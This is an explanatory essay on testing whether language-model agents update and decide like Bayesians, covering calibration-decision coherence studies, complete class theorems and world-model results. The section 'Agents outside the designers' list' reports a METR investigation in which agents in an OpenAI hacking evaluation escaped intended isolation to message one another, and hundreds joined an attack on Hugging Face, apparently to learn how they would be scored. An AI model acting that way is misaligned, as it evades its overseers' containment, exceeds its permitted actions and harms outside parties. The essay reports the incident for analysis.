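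One test for Bayesian updating relies on the fact that a Bayesian can't expect her own forecast to move in a particular direction. Before the first toss, the forecaster with the two coins gives heads 50%. Afterwards she will say 68% or 32%, each with equal probability, and these average 50%. This is the *martingale* property, which Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) use to test language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* If a model's forecasts drift upwards on average as it reads tosses drawn from its own forecasts, it isn't updating a fixed prior. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this alongside more recent work on whether training can improve such updating, then examines how a model's beliefs affect its decisions when somebody specifies the losses.

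The claim about agents requires knowing whether a model acts on the probabilities it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues work out what must hold if it does (*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, 2026). Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of having a disease. If that figure contains everything the model knows about whether they have it, the patients it diagnoses as ill should be no more likely to be ill than the others. As the stated probability rises, the model should also shift towards actions that are better when the disease is present.

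These tests don't assume a particular utility function, but they do assume that utility depends only on the action and the patient's condition. If utility could also depend on the evidence, any behaviour would fit some utility function, just as any behaviour fits some loss when an observer can choose the loss freely. In four medical settings, the models' decisions reflected information about patients that their stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

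*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses problems with the same structure as the inspector's, in which a model must either intervene or hold off. In one of five versions, the loss is 2 for a needless intervention and 10 for a missed event, so the model should intervene when the probability of the event is at least one in six. The researchers first ask for the probability alone. Then, in a fresh conversation, they give the model the same evidence and the losses, and ask for both a probability and a decision. A Bayesian's probability would not change with the losses.

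Six small models, with about 2 to 12 billion parameters, often failed this test. Their probabilities shifted once payoffs appeared, and they chose actions that didn't follow from the probabilities they had just stated. The same researchers describe larger frontier models as imperfect but fairly coherent. They then trained the small models on examples that paired each model's own earlier probability with the best action given that probability. This made the models much more consistent, and the improvement often carried over to new subjects and new ways of describing the costs.

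Here, the models became consistent because they were trained directly on the rule for maximising expected utility, not because inconsistent models kept losing to dominating alternatives. In another part of the experiment, the researchers replaced one of the costs with irrelevant text. The right response was then to state a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision, since there is no expected loss to minimise without both costs. Models trained for this learned to identify the missing cost, but they became worse at deciding when both costs were given.

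### Agents outside the designers' list

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an evaluation of hacking skills in which many AI agents worked on separate tasks. The designers meant to keep the agents isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR thinks their main aim was to learn how the evaluation would score them. It relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the huge volume of records, and it says these tools are often unreliable.

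Suppose the designers had written out a table of states like the inspector's, listing the possible weaknesses in each piece of software, with the agent working alone in every state. Two policies that differ only in what they do on meeting other agents would have the same risk in every listed state, so neither could dominate the other, and no prior over those states could favour one. An agent could therefore be undominated and Bayes-optimal by the designers' table whatever it did in situations outside the table.

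The list had another gap, because some of the tasks were impossible. The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had not built such a check. Explaining the agents' conduct with a prior would therefore require including a state in which the check existed.

For the theorem to apply, the designers would have needed states that specify how the surroundings respond to each policy, as with the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Adding "other agents are within reach" to the list would not have been enough. Many agents ran on the same models, so a change in a model's policy would also have changed the messages those agents found on the message board.

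The incident also makes it harder to tell which loss function describes the agents. The evaluation scored each agent on its own task, yet some agents risked their own results by running experiments to get information for the group. A loss that counted every agent's result would explain this, but so might a belief that shared discoveries would eventually help the agent itself. Their conduct alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

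In training, developers can build the environments themselves, which should make it easier to list all the states. That still didn't prevent surprises. METR also mentions earlier incidents from training, which it did not investigate.

### What competence implies

If an agent might face any computable environment, every policy is undominated, so undominated behaviour reveals little about the agent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger assumption that the agent succeeds at a wide range of goals.

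The environment has finitely many situations. The agent always sees which one it is in, every situation is reachable from every other, and the chances of moving between them don't change over time. The agent receives a goal, which may be a series of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such series. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable, where δ is its permitted failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy succeeds half the time, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time.

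By the theorem, one can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, up to a limited error. In the proof, the agent is given goals that it can meet in either of two ways, and its choice shows which way is more likely to succeed. For example, suppose a button sometimes opens a door. The agent can press a left lever and win if the door opens at most k times in 100 presses, or press a right lever and win if it opens more often than that. If an optimal agent chooses right when k is 29 and left when k is 30, we can infer that the button opens the door about 30% of the time, without anyone pressing it.

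For a transition with probability P, the error is at most the square root of 2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)). If P is 50%, δ is 0.1 and the goals have up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points of the truth. Longer goals can make up for poor performance. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best success rate on goals with up to 1,001 sub-goals, the estimate is still within about 7.1 points.

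The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.1% could be almost 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability. An agent could meet the standard while treating a rare disaster as impossible. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about the next step, its choices allow no useful estimate, even when they are optimal.

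| | Wald's theorem in the finite case | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent pursues | One fixed loss | Many goals, each given to the agent |
| What varies | The unknown state | The goal, within one environment |
| Standard | No available policy dominates the agent's | Success close to the best achievable on every goal up to a certain length |
| Randomising | Required for the proof | The agent's policy is deterministic |
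| Irreversible actions | Allowed | Excluded |
| Conclusion | The policy is optimal for some prior, however inaccurate | The choices reveal approximately correct probabilities |

The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives a reason to think that the agent's implied beliefs are accurate, which Wald's theorem does not. But it requires a stronger premise, that the agent comes close to the best success rate on many long goals. An agent that presses buttons at random may be undominated, but it will not meet this premise. The proof needs good performance on only n suitably chosen goals, so the premise is a little less demanding than it sounds.

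A language-model agent in use doesn't meet the other conditions. It sees only part of its surroundings, other people change them, and it can take actions that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. It also samples its words unless someone turns sampling off. In training, a developer could build an environment that meets the conditions and measure the agent against the best policy. For most work outside such environments, nobody knows the best achievable success rate. However, Richens and colleagues found that their method can recover accurate models from agents that strongly violate the competence premise, so failing the conditions doesn't show that an agent lacks a world model.

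The conclusion is also about what information the policy contains, not how the agent computes its actions. Someone who knew the agent's response to every goal could calculate the probabilities, but the agent itself might never do so. In that respect, the conclusion is still that the agent acts as if it had a world model.

### Records, plans and coins

In Richens and colleagues' setting, the agent is told which goal to pursue. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told their goal and observe only their own history. Whatever such an agent has learned about its task and surroundings must then be in its memory, so the memory assumption matters more.

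Within one conversation, a language model has something close to perfect recall, because the text it reads includes the record of its observations and actions. On a long task, that record can grow longer than the model can take in at once. The surrounding software may then drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary. Two conversations share no record unless somebody supplies one, so they are like the two clerks who couldn't contact each other.

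The same record lets the model randomise among whole plans. It can sample a plan, write it in the record, and read it at later steps.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a written record makes choices more consistent. The researchers gave four models cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. Each model stated the probability of the condition in one conversation, and in another saw the same case and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers then looked for the losses assigned to a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions, given its stated probabilities.

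With the best-fitting costs, between 61% and 82% of decisions matched the action with the lowest expected loss, depending on the model. When the researchers copied the model's stated probability into the second conversation, the match rose to between 85% and 100%. With the costs that the models reported, only 24% to 60% of decisions matched.

A model that has written a plan may still depart from it at any point, because it produces each further action from its weights and the record. If training had found a Bayes-optimal policy for the task, this would do no harm, because working out each step afresh would produce the actions in the plan. Otherwise the model may do worse than if it had kept to the plan, like the inspector who applied her worst-case method again after the first test.

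Training comes closer to meeting the assumption that a whole policy is chosen once. A change to the weights alters what the model would do in every situation, and training evaluates the change by its average effect over many complete attempts. But training adjusts the weights in small steps from their starting values, so it doesn't compare all available policies and may never try one that dominates the policy it ends with.

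Designers can't determine an agent's memory from their plans alone, either. In the July incident, the designers intended each agent to start alone, but later agents could use the message board to read what earlier ones had found and continue from there.

### Predicting one problem from another

Calling a language-model agent Bayesian is informative if a prior inferred from its behaviour in one problem, combined with the same loss function, predicts its behaviour in another.

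Yamin and colleagues ran something close to this test in the diagnosis study, though they took the beliefs from the models' statements and inferred the loss. They predicted how much the models would improve if given the true probability for each case while their fitted loss stayed the same. The predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements, so larger predicted gains tended, if anything, to go with smaller real ones. The reason seems to be that the loss changed. Once the prompt contained an explicit probability, the models acted as if deferring had become worse relative to making a mistake.

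When the researchers fitted new costs to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75, but this fit used the behaviour they were trying to predict. Telling the models which costs to use worked better. Predictions that assumed the models would adopt the stated costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. Some models moved only partway towards those costs, some overshot them, and some moved in the wrong direction. These results come from one kind of decision and four models, and newer models might do better.

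An experimenter could use the example of the inspector's machines to run a sharper version of the test on a language-model agent. As before, the loss is 10 for shipping a faulty machine and 2 for holding a safe one.

1. Check the loss. Tell the agent what share of each batch is faulty, and find the share at which it switches from shipping to holding. With these losses, it should switch at one in six. If it switches at one in four, it is treating an accident as three times as bad as a delay, and the later calculations should use that ratio. The price of a test needs a similar check.

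2. Infer the prior. Give the agent a description of a new batch without the share of faults. Suppose it holds an untested machine from the batch, but ships one that passes a free test with an accuracy of only 55%. The first choice puts its prior probability of a fault above 16.7%, and the second puts it below 19.6%.

3. Predict. Offer the agent up to two tests with an accuracy of 80%, at a cost of 0.1 each, on a machine from the same batch. For every prior between 16.7% and 19.6%, the best plan is to test once and follow the result.

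The experimenter should record the prediction before the last step and not adjust the prior or the loss afterwards. One success would prove little, because testing once and following the result is also an obvious habit. The experimenter therefore needs several batches that call for different plans, since a fixed habit can't produce the right plan for all of them. For example, if the agent's choices about another batch imply a prior of 40%, the agent should test again after a good result and ship only if both results are good.

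Each problem should start in a fresh conversation with the same description of the batch, so the agent can't copy its earlier choices. A failure would show that the agent's prior, its loss or its way of choosing had changed between problems, but finding out which would take further checks.

The prior implied by an undominated agent's plan in one problem may not predict its plan in the next. The inspector who minimises her worst-case loss has an undominated plan in every version of the problem. But with the losses fixed at 10 and 2, her implied probability of a fault is 16.7% with no test, 44.4% with one free test and 20.2% when she can buy two tests. The complete class theorem supplies a prior for each plan, but none of these three priors would correctly predict her next plan.
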